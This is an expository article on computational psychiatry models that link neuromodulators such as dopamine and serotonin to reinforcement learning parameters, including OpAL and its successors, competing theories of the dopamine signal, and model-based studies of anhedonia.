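# Computational psychiatry models of how neuromodulators shape motivation

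## What do models of motivation contain, and where do neuromodulators enter them?

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models of learning and decision making to study mental illness. Researchers describe a computation that a healthy brain performs, such as working out which of two actions brings more reward, and then ask what change to that computation would produce a given symptom. Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015), in *Computational Psychiatry*, present the approach as a remedy for a weakness of psychiatric diagnostic manuals, which define disorders by their symptoms without giving the mechanisms behind them.

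Motivation suits computational modeling because much of it can be described with quantities, such as how large a reward seems and how much effort, delay or risk a person will accept to get it. Most models of motivation come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent uses rewards and punishments to learn which actions to take. A typical model has only a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and researchers have proposed that neuromodulators set several of them. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change the way many neurons respond and learn, in addition to any direct excitation or inhibition.

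### The basic learner

Take an agent that chooses again and again between two slot machines, A and B. For each machine it stores one number, Q, the reward it expects. When a choice pays out a reward r, the agent computes the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected:

δ = σr − Q

The reward sensitivity σ converts the objective size of the reward into its subjective size. An agent with σ = 0.5 treats a prize of 10 as if it were 5. The agent then corrects its expectation by a fraction of the error:

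Q ← Q + αδ

That fraction is the learning rate α, which lies between 0 and 1. The machine that the agent did not choose keeps its old value. Over many trials, this rule turns Q into a running average in which recent rewards weigh most, and α determines how quickly the influence of older rewards fades. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the rule of thumb that an α near 1/N averages over roughly the last N outcomes. The best value depends on the environment. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* (Neville, Mendl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rat that learns how much sugar solution a trough will deliver. A high learning rate gives the rat better forecasts when the volume changes rapidly but systematically. When the volume merely fluctuates around a fixed average,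 a low rate works better because the rat's forecast shifts less with each random variation.

Values alone do not settle what the agent does. Most models turn them into choices with the softmax rule, which for two options is

P(A) = exp(βQ(A)) / [exp(βQ(A)) + exp(βQ(B))]

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A. The inverse temperature β, a name borrowed from physics, is how consistently the agent chooses the option it values more. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it takes the better-looking option almost every time. Some randomness is useful, because an agent that never tries the worse-looking machine cannot find out that it was wrong about it.

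The three trials below apply the equations to an agent that starts with no expectations and has σ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Each machine pays either 1 or nothing.

| Trial | Q(A) and Q(B) before | P(A) | Choice and reward | δ | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | A pays 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Q(A) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.73 | A pays 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Q(A) = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.62 | B pays 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Q(B) = 0.5 |

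On the fourth trial, the agent chooses B with probability 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same three outcomes would have left Q(A) at 0.09 and Q(B) at 0.1, and the agent would still choose almost at random.

If reward sensitivity (σ) is halved instead, Q(A) rises only to 0.25 after the first win, and the chance of choosing A again drops from 0.73 to 0.62. Halving β while leaving σ unchanged also gives 0.62, and the two agents' choice probabilities remain equal on every later trial. Their choices in this task therefore can't reveal which agent is less sensitive to reward and which chooses more randomly. This ambiguity matters for research on anhedonia, which is reduced pleasure in or reaction to reward. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, list ten constructs that might be altered in anhedonia, including reward sensitivity and choice randomness, and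 suggest that variable choice may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

### Delay, effort and risk

The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, so a reward d steps away is worth γᵈ times its full value. For example, an agent might choose between 4 points now and 10 points after five steps. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the agent waits. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth about 0.3, so the agent takes the 4 points.

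Learning about delayed rewards needs a fuller prediction error. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form, which with reward sensitivity added is

δ = σr + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the total discounted reward the agent expects from a situation. If nothing follows the reward, the middle term is zero and the equation reduces to the simple one. Otherwise, a promising situation can produce a positive δ before any reward arrives, so value passes backwards from a meal to the smell that comes before it.

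Schweighofer and Doya advise against pushing γ towards 1 because long-range predictions are unreliable in a changing world and take longer to learn. Discounting by γ is also equivalent to not discounting while facing a constant chance of death, 1 − γ, at every step. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore behaves like one that does not discount but has a 10% chance of dying before each next step. People and animals do not follow the formula exactly. They are more sensitive to differences between short delays than between long ones, and a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + Kd), fits their behaviour better.

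Models usually subtract a term for effort from the expected reward. Risk can enter less directly. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008) treats the value of a prospect as the product of three functions, one each for the amount, delay and probability of the reward. A curve in the function for amount or probability is enough to make an agent favor or avoid gambles. For example, if the subjective value of r points is r/(r + 10), which levels off as r grows, ten points for certain are worth 0.5, while a coin-flip for twenty is worth only 0.33, although both yield ten points on average. The agent therefore avoids the gamble without a separate parameter for caution. Richer models also let the agent plan with a learned map of consequences instead of relying on stored values.

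### The circuit

The basal ganglia, a group of connected nuclei deep in the brain, are an unusually specific candidate for where the brain implements models of this kind. The cerebral cortex sends information about the current situation and possible actions mainly to the striatum, the largest input structure of the basal ganglia. Two routes lead from the striatum through the thalamus back to the cortex.

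Graybiel (2025), in *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, sets out the classical account of these routes. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia continually inhibit the thalamus. In the direct or "go" pathway, striatal neurons with D1 dopamine receptors inhibit those output nuclei, which frees the thalamus and promotes movement. In the indirect or "no-go" pathway, striatal neurons with D2 receptors inhibit the external part of the globus pallidus. This releases the subthalamic nucleus from inhibition, and it excites the output nuclei, so the thalamus is more inhibited and movement is less likely. According to the review *Neuroplasticity in Parkinson’s disease*, dopamine excites the D1 neurons and inhibits the D2 neurons. More dopamine should therefore favour action. Opponent-pathway models build on this account by having the two pathways track benefits and costs separately.

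The classical account of "go" and "no-go" pathways has held up for nearly 40 years, with amendments, but is best taken as a first approximation. Recordings in mice show neurons in both pathways active at the same time, which suggests that they may work together. Graybiel describes a second pair of direct and indirect pathways, which run to the dopamine neurons from striosomes, patches that make up about a fifth of the striatum. When researchers stimulated the striosomal D1 neurons in mice, movement and dopamine release fell, the opposite of what would be expected of "go" neurons. How these striosomal pathways affect learning is still unknown.

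The dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain, in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Their background firing rate is around 4 times a second, with occasional brief bursts at about 20 times a second. Animal recordings link the bursts to δ. The neurons respond to an unexpected reward or to a cue that predicts a reward. When an expected reward does not come, their firing dips only slightly because the background rate is already low.

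Many theories give the background level of dopamine a different role from the bursts. One theory, discussed in the meta-analysis *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, is that dopamine signals the average rate of reward and so governs how vigorously an animal acts. But some parts of the striatum may not have a steady background level. Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, simulated a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre across, with some 40,000 release sites. With values typical of the dorsal striatum, slow firing produced scattered hot spots with almost no dopamine between them. The same firing produced a pervasive level of dopamine in the ventral striatum, which clears dopamine about a third as fast.

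Their simulation also suggests how the two receptor types would register δ. D1 receptors, nearly empty at rest, responded to a burst within about 50 milliseconds. D2 receptors were about 55% occupied at rest, took at least five seconds to recover from a burst, and fell only to about 45% when all firing stopped for a full second. If that is right, accounts in which D2 neurons learn from brief dips in dopamine need to explain how such a small change in occupancy could drive learning.

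### Doya's proposal

Dopamine is one of several neuromodulators with widespread connections, and the basic learner has several parameters. *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (Doya, 1999), a two-page conference abstract, matched them one to one, and a full paper followed in 2002. Doya started from an engineering problem. Robots of the time could learn only after a human expert had tuned α, β and γ for the task by trial and error, whereas even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without anyone tuning them. He inferred that brains must have some way of setting their own learning parameters. Neuromodulators were a natural candidate because a few small clusters of neurons send them to most of the brain, which suits a setting that applies everywhere at once.

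| Neuromodulator | Where its neurons lie | Proposed role | What more of it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Ventral tegmental area, substantia nigra pars compacta | Prediction error, δ | Raise the value of what the agent has just done |
| Serotonin | Dorsal and median raphe nuclei | Discount factor, γ | Make the agent more patient |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus | Inverse temperature, β | Make choices more consistent |
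| Acetylcholine | Septum, nucleus of Meynert, pedunculopontine nucleus | Learning rate, α | Speed up learning, and forgetting |

Dopamine's role differs from the others because the prediction error is a signal that the brain would compute at every outcome, while α, β and γ are settings that may hold for minutes or years. The dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, matters most for serotonin because it projects densely to the forebrain. Doya also suggested that many mental disorders arise when learning systems "run away".

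The scheme is a hypothesis, and its main strength is that each row of the table makes a prediction that an experiment can contradict. Dopamine's row has the best support. The other pairings are less clear-cut, partly by Doya's own account. His 2008 review lists rat experiments that tie dopamine and noradrenaline, as well as serotonin, to choices about delayed reward, and human experiments that tie serotonin to how greedily people choose. For noradrenaline, OIST cites proposals that brief activity favours the best response while sustained activity promotes exploration, so more noradrenaline could raise or lower β depending on the timing. Acetylcholine is also not the only neuromodulator linked to the learning rate. In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, a drug that acts on dopamine and noradrenaline changed how strongly recent prediction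 errors adjusted people's learning rates.

Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, proposed an early competing theory in which serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent and its slow background signal represents the long-run average reward. Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions*, contrasted the discounting account with another theory, that serotonin simply inhibits behaviour. On this theory, serotonin makes an animal move less, which will make it look patient in any test of waiting.

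### Fitted numbers and physical ones

The word "parameter" has two different meanings in this literature. An algorithmic parameter, such as α or γ, is part of a description of how an agent learns and chooses. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by recording a person's choices and finding the value that makes those choices most probable under the model. The estimate therefore depends on the model. Adding a parameter for effort, for example, may change the estimate of reward sensitivity.

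A biophysical parameter describes the tissue, such as the number of receptors on a cell. Ejdrup and colleagues needed a set of these parameters for their simulation, including a 6% chance that a nerve impulse releases dopamine at a given site and about 3,000 molecules in each release. Experimenters can measure such quantities, at least in principle, without having the animal make choices.

Doya's proposal connects the two, but only by naming a chemical. Suppose that a person's dopamine transporters, the proteins that clear dopamine away, worked at a third of the usual speed. The simulation predicts how dopamine levels would change, but it doesn't include choices, so it cannot predict whether the person would seem to have a higher σ, a higher β or a different learning rate. This gap is common. *Modulation of Dopamine for Adaptive Learning* (Inglis, Valentin and Ashby, 2020) observes that most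 theories of adjustable learning rates do not attempt to describe the neural circuitry that would adjust them.

### Why an emulation would need both

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that matches only the brain's outputs a simulation.

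The builders of a brain emulation would work with biophysical parameters and would probably have to guess many of them. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) write that the most foreseeable route starts from high-resolution microscope images of brain tissue. Electron microscopy shows which neurons connect but reveals little about their receptors, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that current brain models still largely omit neuromodulation. Average values from other brains might not be good enough, because people differ. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of this gene is associated with better working memory.

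They also point out that missing synapses could erase or distort memories. Questions about the person's past might expose that damage, but an error in serotonin signalling could be harder to notice. If serotonin does set the discount factor, which remains in dispute, such an error might act like the change from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.5 in the earlier example. In that case, the emulated person would remember the same life and understand the same offer, but would take the 4 points where the original would have waited for the 10.

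## How does dopamine change the weight given to benefits and costs?

The basic learner stores one value for each action. If pressing a lever brings food but takes effort, the model combines the two into that value, so no setting can make the effort count for more on one day than on another. Collins and Frank (2014) separate benefits from costs in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*. In their model, one pathway through the striatum records an action's benefits and the other records its costs, and dopamine sets how much each record counts.

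### Two records for each action

OpAL is an actor-critic model, in which a critic predicts reward and an actor selects actions. The critic learns in the same way as the basic learner, with reward sensitivity set to 1.

OpAL has two actors, and both learn from the critic's prediction error, δ. One stores a weight G, for "go", for each action. G stands for the strength of the connections from the cortex to the D1 neurons of the direct pathway. The other actor stores a weight N, for "no-go", which stands for the connections to the D2 neurons of the indirect pathway. Both weights start at 1 and change after every outcome:

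G ← G + α × G × δ

N ← N − α × N × δ

An outcome that is better than expected raises G and lowers N, and one that is worse than expected does the opposite. "Cost" in OpAL therefore includes the absence of an expected reward as well as effort and pain, since all three add to N.

The model's Hebbian term makes each update proportional to the weight it changes, which is unusual. The term is named after Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Connections in the striatum change when cortical input, activity in the striatal neuron and dopamine coincide, and the equations use the weight to represent the striatal neuron's activity.

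Multiplying each update by the current weight makes learning compound, like interest. Suppose that α is 0.1 and every error is either +1 or −1. For two good options, five positive errors raise G from 1 to 1.61, and ten raise it to 2.59. For two poor options, five negative errors lower G from 1 to 0.59, and ten lower it to 0.35. G therefore differs by 0.98 between the good options but by only 0.24 between the poor ones. N has the opposite pattern, with larger differences between poor options than between good ones. Real errors shrink as the critic's predictions improve, so the gaps grow more slowly than in this example, but Collins and Frank's simulations show the same pattern.

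### The choice rule

When the agent has to choose, it combines the two weights for each action:

Act = β(1 + D)G − β(1 − D)N

It then puts the Act values through the softmax rule. D is the dopamine balance, which Collins and Frank write as ρ. At D = 0, benefits and costs count equally. A positive D gives more weight to benefits, and a negative D gives more weight to costs.

Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses between a risky option (G = 1.5, N = 1.2) and a safe one (G = 1.0, N = 0.75). The risky option has both larger benefits (G) and larger costs (N).

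| D | Act, risky | Act, safe | Chance of choosing risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.05 | −0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| +0.5 | 1.65 | 1.125 | 0.63 |

The agent has the same record of past outcomes and the same learned weights in all three rows. A brain emulation could therefore copy every learned weight correctly and still gamble more than the original person because its dopamine level was wrong.

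The risky option's Act value exceeds the safe option's by 0.05 + 0.95D, and β only multiplies this gap. When D is 0, doubling β raises the chance of a risky choice from 0.51 to 0.52, and no positive value of β makes the agent prefer the safe option. Lowering D below about −0.05 makes the gap negative, so the agent then prefers the safe option.

D multiplies the sum of the differences between two options in G and in N, so it has the most influence when one option has both larger benefits and larger costs. If one option's benefits are larger by 0.5 and its costs are smaller by 0.5, the sum is zero and D has no effect. Without the Hebbian term, G would rise by exactly as much as N fell, so N would always equal 2 − G and the choice rule would reduce to Act = 2β(G − 1 + D). Dopamine would then add the same amount to Act for every action and would not affect the choice between them.

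Rats behave roughly as the rule predicts. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, cite a maze experiment in which healthy rats climbed a barrier to reach four food pellets rather than take two without climbing. Rats with depleted dopamine took the two pellets, but when the researchers removed that option, they climbed too. These results are hard to explain if low dopamine simply makes an animal choose at random or stop acting.

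### Choosing and learning

Dopamine also acts more slowly, through learning. In OpAL, the two actors can have different learning rates, which Collins and Frank use to represent dopamine at the time of the outcome. A high background level could keep D2 receptors from responding to brief dips in dopamine, so the agent would learn little from disappointment. A low level would make the dips affect learning more. This mechanism is uncertain because D2 receptors barely responded to brief dips in the simulation by Ejdrup and colleagues.

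Optogenetics, which uses light to switch on chosen groups of neurons, can separate effects on learning from effects on choice by varying when the neurons are stimulated. Kravitz and colleagues (2012) stimulated neurons in mice just after the animal had acted. Stimulating D1 neurons made the mouse repeat the action later, and stimulating D2 neurons made it avoid the action. Tai and colleagues (2012) stimulated neurons during the choice itself, and the mice chose as if the value of one action had just gone up (for D1) or down (for D2). This effect depended on what the animal had recently earned from each action, so the light was not just forcing a movement. Collins and Frank's OpAL model reproduces both results in simulation.

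Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, so studying patients allows a test in people. In *Cognitive Reinforcement Learning in Parkinson's Disease*, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) tested a forerunner of OpAL, which predicted that patients off medication would learn poorly from positive feedback, and that dopamine medication would correct this but might impair learning from negative feedback. Participants chose between pairs of symbols and were told after each choice whether it was correct. In the easiest pair, one symbol was correct on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. The researchers then paired each of these two with the other symbols. Patients on medication were better at choosing the symbol that had usually been correct than at avoiding the one that had usually been incorrect. Patients off medication showed the opposite pattern.

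Jaskir and Frank cite half a dozen more studies with the same pattern, but not all the evidence fits it. In *Dopaminergic Drugs Modulate Learning Rates and Perseveration in Parkinson's Patients*, Rutledge, Lazzaro and colleagues found that medication changed learning from positive outcomes but not from negative ones. It also made patients less likely to repeat a choice regardless of reward, which the standard learning models do not explain. In *Separating the effect of reward from corrective feedback during learning*, medicated patients improved less with reward than healthy people did. That comparison included no unmedicated patients, so medication might still have helped, but it evidently did not restore normal learning from reward.

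The 2004 result doesn't show whether medication changed what patients learned, how they used it, or both, because they were in the same drug state during learning and testing. Collins and Frank discuss two later studies that separate these possibilities. Shiner and colleagues (2012) changed medication only after learning, and patients on medication still did better on choices about reward than on choices about loss. Smittenaar and colleagues (2012) told patients what the outcomes were worth only after they had learned which symbols led to which outcomes. Medication again helped patients choose the most rewarding option, although they could not have learned the values earlier.

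So at least part of the effect arises at the time of choice. Collins and Frank think learning also contributes, because the effects in these two studies were smaller than in the earlier ones and appeared only for rewards, whereas raising dopamine in people most consistently impairs learning from negative outcomes.

The two effects can also reinforce each other. Collins and Frank describe experiments by Beeler and colleagues (2012), in which rodents attempted a motor task while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors. The animals performed badly, as expected. After the drug wore off, they still learned the task more slowly than animals that had never tried it or had received the drug without the task. They had apparently learned to avoid the right movements while in the low-dopamine state. Correcting the dopamine level later would restore D at once, but the changes made to G and N during that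 period would remain.

### When the weights fade

In OpAL, G and N both eventually shrink when an action always takes effort and then pays off. Möller and Bogacz (2019), in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, traced this flaw to the Hebbian term. After some practice, the critic's prediction settles between the effort and the payoff, so the prediction error is −d during the effort and +d at the payoff. The effort multiplies G by (1 − αd) and the payoff multiplies it by (1 + αd), so each repetition multiplies G by 1 − α²d², which is less than 1. N shrinks by the same factor.

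Both weights therefore shrink every time the agent performs the action. With α = 0.3 and d = 1, they lose 9% each time, and 39% is left after ten repetitions. Eventually both reach zero. An agent that has performed two actions thousands of times would then choose between them at random, however much the actions differed. Changing the learning rates can only slow the decline.

Möller and Bogacz offer a different model, in which G converges on the average payoff of an action and N on its average cost. There is no need for a separate critic, because the agent predicts the outcome from the weights themselves:

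δ = r − (G − N)/2

G ← G + αf(δ) − λG

N ← N + αf(−δ) − λN

The function f leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by ε, which lies between 0 and 1. Payoffs therefore raise G and disappointments raise N, in each case by more than the other weight falls. The last term makes both weights decay slowly at the rate λ, because otherwise they would grow without limit. The model learns accurately only if α is small and the decay matches the asymmetry, with 2λ = α(1 − ε). When the match is poor, dopamine still shifts the balance between payoffs and costs, but less strongly.

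In one simulation, an effort with a cost of 20 alternated with a payoff of 20. A learner that stored one value per action would settle on a value near zero and could not distinguish this action from doing nothing. In Möller and Bogacz's model, the learned payoff (G) and the learned cost (N) both approach 20, so a rise in dopamine makes the action attractive and a fall makes it unattractive.

The update rule comes from Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), who designed it for another purpose in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*. In their model, G − N tracks the average reward and G + N tracks how widely rewards vary. The weights can represent either benefits and costs or average and variability because the rule gives roughly the same weights to an action that always costs 20 and then pays 20 as to a coin-flip between losing 20 and winning 20. If the striatum learns this way, dopamine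 could not make an animal more willing to work for rewards without also making it more willing to gamble.

Möller and Bogacz tested their model on an experiment by Salamone and colleagues, who let rats press a lever for tasty pellets or eat plain chow for free. Undrugged rats ate 7.2 grams of pellets and 3.9 of chow. After a dose of haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors, they ate 2.1 grams of pellets and 7 of chow. When both foods were free, the rats ate almost only pellets with or without the drug, so they still preferred them. The model reproduces these results if haloperidol removes a quarter of dopamine's restraining effect on the no-go pathway, which makes the effort of pressing count for more. This is a weak test, however, because Möller and Bogacz adjusted four parameters to match eight average amounts of food.

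A better test would measure the connections directly. In OpAL, strong connections change more than weak ones because the weight multiplies the update. In Möller and Bogacz's model, strong connections should strengthen less than weak ones because they also decay more. Möller and Bogacz suggest measuring this at single spines, the small bumps on a neuron where it receives input.

### Letting reward history set D

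Jaskir and Frank keep the Hebbian term and address the fading in another way. Their version, OpAL*, divides each prediction error by the range of available rewards, which stops large rewards from causing wild changes. It also lowers the actors' learning rate as the agent becomes more certain of how rewarding its surroundings are. In simulations, the weights kept the options in the right order for 1,000 trials. The equations still make the weights decay, but slowly enough to do little harm over that period.

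OpAL* also changes what D is. In the original model, the researcher picks one value of D for each simulated individual. OpAL* adds a "meta-critic" that counts wins and losses across all actions and estimates the overall chance of reward, p. D stays at zero until that estimate is at least one standard deviation away from 0.5. After that,

D = k(p − 0.5)

where k sets how strongly reward history moves dopamine. In rich surroundings D is positive and the agent relies on G, which is better at separating good options. In lean surroundings D is negative and it relies on N, which is better at separating poor ones.

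This helps most in lean environments. Suppose one slot machine pays out 30% of the time and another pays out 20%. A basic learner that has found the better machine still loses on it often, so its estimate for that machine falls below its estimate for the one it has barely tried, and it switches back. It keeps switching until it has learned both values well. In OpAL*, repeated disappointments compound in N, so the model distinguishes the two machines sooner. Jaskir and Frank compared OpAL* with a version whose D stayed at zero and a version without the Hebbian term, over a wide range of parameters. OpAL* generally learned the best option faster than either, and in lean environments its lead over the fixed-D version roughly doubled as the number of options grew from two to six. Without the Hebbian term, letting D vary brought no such benefit.

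In these simulations, D can turn one pathway off entirely instead of only shifting the balance between the two. Jaskir and Frank set k to 20, so an estimated reward rate of 0.75 gives D = 5. Since they do not let either pathway's contribution fall below zero, the agent then ignores N and multiplies G by six. For the animal and human data, they used much smaller values of k, at most 1.1. The simulations therefore show that a strong version of the mechanism would be useful, but they don't show that brains use it.

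The most informative data come from Zalocusky and colleagues (2016), who stimulated D2 neurons in rats as they chose between a small guaranteed reward and a gamble with the same average reward. Rats that normally preferred the gamble became more cautious, while rats that were already cautious did not change. OpAL* predicts a large effect in the gamblers and a small one in the cautious rats. If the stimulation had just made choices more random, the cautious rats should have gambled more. Jaskir and Frank also used OpAL* to fit human gambling data, including the effect of a drug that boosts dopamine.

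In OpAL*, two people with identical dopamine systems would differ in D if one had lived with fewer rewards. The stable traits are k and the amount of evidence needed to change D. A drug that raises D has the same effect on choice as a run of good luck, but it gives the agent no information about its surroundings. Performance suffers when the estimate of richness is wrong.

### What does dopamine signal?

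All these models assume that dopamine carries δ when an outcome arrives and something like D when the agent chooses. Neither assumption is settled. Dopamine could carry both signals if bursts carried the error and the background level carried motivation, but Möller and Bogacz point out that fast changes in dopamine also seem to carry motivation. Striatal neurons would then need another way to distinguish the two signals. Neurons that release acetylcholine might provide one, but that is a guess.

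The evidence that dopamine signals value comes partly from Hamid and colleagues (2016), who found that dopamine in the rat striatum rose and fell with the recent rate of reward. OpAL* bases its changing dopamine term, D, on this result. Mohebi and colleagues (2019) found that dopamine release could follow reward rate even when the firing of dopamine neurons did not, which suggests that local processes in the striatum control part of the release. If so, recordings from the cell bodies could support the prediction-error account even though the striatum also receives a dopamine signal that those recordings miss.

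Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argued that dopamine sets a learning rate. They followed mice from their first encounter with a cue that predicted water. Mice with larger initial dopamine responses to the reward later learned the useful behaviour better. If dopamine had been teaching them the cue's value, they should also have developed a stronger response to the cue, but they did not. The effects of stimulating dopamine neurons at realistic strengths also fitted a learning rate better than a prediction error.

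*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) proposes, more radically, that animals learn by looking back from an important event to what usually came before it, rather than by predicting forwards from a cue. On this account, dopamine marks the events that are worth explaining in this way. The paper reports several experiments in mice where this account predicted dopamine release and the prediction-error account did not.

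Qian and colleagues (2025) responded in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* with an experiment for which the two theories predict different results. They trained mice on a smell that predicted a reward and then added extra rewards. Dopamine and licking responses to the smell shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another smell signaled them. The retrospective theory did not predict this pattern, but a prediction-error model did, as long as it also represented the waiting time between trials as a situation with its own value.

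That result supports the prediction-error account, but it also shows how much the account's fit depends on the rest of the model. In *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) likewise built a more detailed model to cover many findings that the simple formula does not fit. If modelers can add enough detail in this way, the prediction-error account becomes harder to refute.

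*Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) adds a second signal to the error δ. Because the motor cortex and cerebellum also control movement, the basal ganglia must learn from actions they did not choose. The paper therefore models dopamine as the sum of δ and "action surprise", the squared distance between the action taken and the one the basal ganglia would normally have produced. In simulated navigation and reaching tasks, agents with this extra term learned well while another controller chose some or all of the actions. Agents with δ alone learned more slowly, and they learned nothing when the other controller chose every action. The model also explains why movement-related dopamine fades with practice. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) have since recorded a related signal in the tail of the striatum in mice,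 which tracked how unexpected an action was and did not depend on reward.

Different parts of the striatum most likely receive different mixtures of these signals, of which prediction error is the best supported. A phrase like "dopamine gain", meaning how strongly dopamine affects its targets, is therefore ambiguous. The table shows what a higher gain would probably do on each account.

| If dopamine carries | Choices today | Choices after long experience |
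|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Unchanged | Quicker learning; overvalued rewards if only positive errors grow |
| Value | Benefits count for more | Altered only by the outcomes of the new choices |
| Learning rate | Unchanged | Quicker learning and larger swings after each outcome |
| Retrospective cause | Unchanged | More cues and actions linked to reward, some of them wrongly |
| Action surprise | Unchanged | Quicker copying of practised movements, rewarded or not |

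The overvaluation in the first row can be large. If a machine pays 1 half the time and the gain doubles only positive errors, the basic learner's estimate settles at about 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the gain doubles errors of both signs, the estimate still settles at 0.5. Because the update is the product of the learning rate α and the error δ, doubling the error has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and choices alone cannot distinguish the two. An experimenter could test whether dopamine is the error or only scales it by adding dopamine when a reward arrives exactly as predicted. The error is then zero, so the animal should learn from the added dopamine only if dopamine is the error itself.

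OpAL's D belongs in the second row. It is the only kind of gain in the table that would change a person's choices before they had any new experience.

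## Can the models reproduce anhedonia and apathy?

Lowering the dopamine balance makes an agent turn down effortful rewards that it used to accept, which looks like apathy, the reduced initiation of goal-directed behaviour. Lower reward sensitivity, slower learning and greater sensitivity to effort can also make an agent look unmotivated. The symptom is therefore easy to reproduce, but it is harder to work out which of these changes has happened in a patient. The distinction matters because the changes imply different causes and probably different treatments.

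### A low plateau or a slow climb

Take a slot machine that pays 1 on 80% of plays. Averaged over many runs, the basic learner's estimate after n plays is

Q = 0.8σ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

The part in brackets climbs from 0 towards 1, and the learning rate α determines how fast. The reward sensitivity σ determines the height of the plateau, 0.8σ.

| Learner | Q after 5 plays | After 10 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
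| σ = 1, α = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| σ halved | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| α halved | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

After five plays, the two impaired learners have learned similar values. After 40, the slow learner's value is close to normal, while the insensitive learner's has leveled off at half of normal.

If dopamine bursts carry the prediction error, weak bursts would act like a lower learning rate (α), which scales the whole error. A lower reward sensitivity (σ) shrinks only the reward term, so the fault would have to occur before the brain computes the error.

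In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) looked for this difference in data from six earlier experiments, with 392 sessions from 313 people. In all six, a cartoon face showed a mouth for a tenth of a second, and participants pressed a key to report whether the mouth was long or short. The two lengths were hard to tell apart. Correct answers for one length earned money 75% of the time and correct answers for the other only 30%, so participants could earn more by pressing the better-rewarded key when in doubt. The strength of a participant's bias toward that key shows how much the rewards have influenced them.

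Higher scores for anhedonic depression were associated with lower reward sensitivity but not with learning rate. Lower sensitivity also explained the behaviour of people with current depression better than slower learning did. A single 0.5 mg dose of pramipexole, a drug that stimulates D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, mainly lowered the learning rate instead. At such a low dose, the drug probably weakens dopamine bursts by acting on receptors through which dopamine neurons limit their own dopamine release.

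The theory predicts this pattern, but parts of it are fragile. The pramipexole result rests on one experiment with 24 people. A model with different parameters for the two groups did not clearly beat a model that treated everyone alike in any of the six datasets, so the group comparisons indicate which parameter is more likely to differ, if either does. The estimates of sensitivity (σ) and the learning rate (α) were also negatively correlated (−0.41), partly because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. To check whether this correlation had created the link with anhedonia, Huys and colleagues simulated the full set of sessions 70 times and repeated the analysis. The median p-value was 0.04 for sensitivity and 0.71 for the learning rate. But changing β has exactly the same effect here as changing σ, as in the slot-machine example, so the anhedonic participants may just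 have chosen more randomly.

### Later studies disagree

Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, found something close to the reverse. They scanned 69 people with depression and 32 without while the participants chose between two symbols, one of which had a 75% chance of giving the better outcome. The outcomes were larger or smaller wins in some blocks and larger or smaller losses in others. Among the depressed participants, those with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate for wins and higher outcome sensitivity. Neither link appeared when the analysis also included the healthy participants. Learning rates for wins rose more in patients whose symptoms improved more after 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, but that comparison included only 28 patients and the effect was barely significant.

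The two studies use "sensitivity" for different things. In the mouth task, σ is the value of a win compared with nothing. In Brown and colleagues' model, outcome sensitivity scales the difference between a large win and a small one, and a separate parameter raises or lowers the value of every outcome. Someone who valued every win less by the same amount would therefore have a low σ in the mouth task but a normal outcome sensitivity in Brown and colleagues' model. A trade-off between the estimates of learning rate and sensitivity would also produce the combination of slower learning and higher sensitivity, although Brown and colleagues' checks suggested that their task could separate the two.

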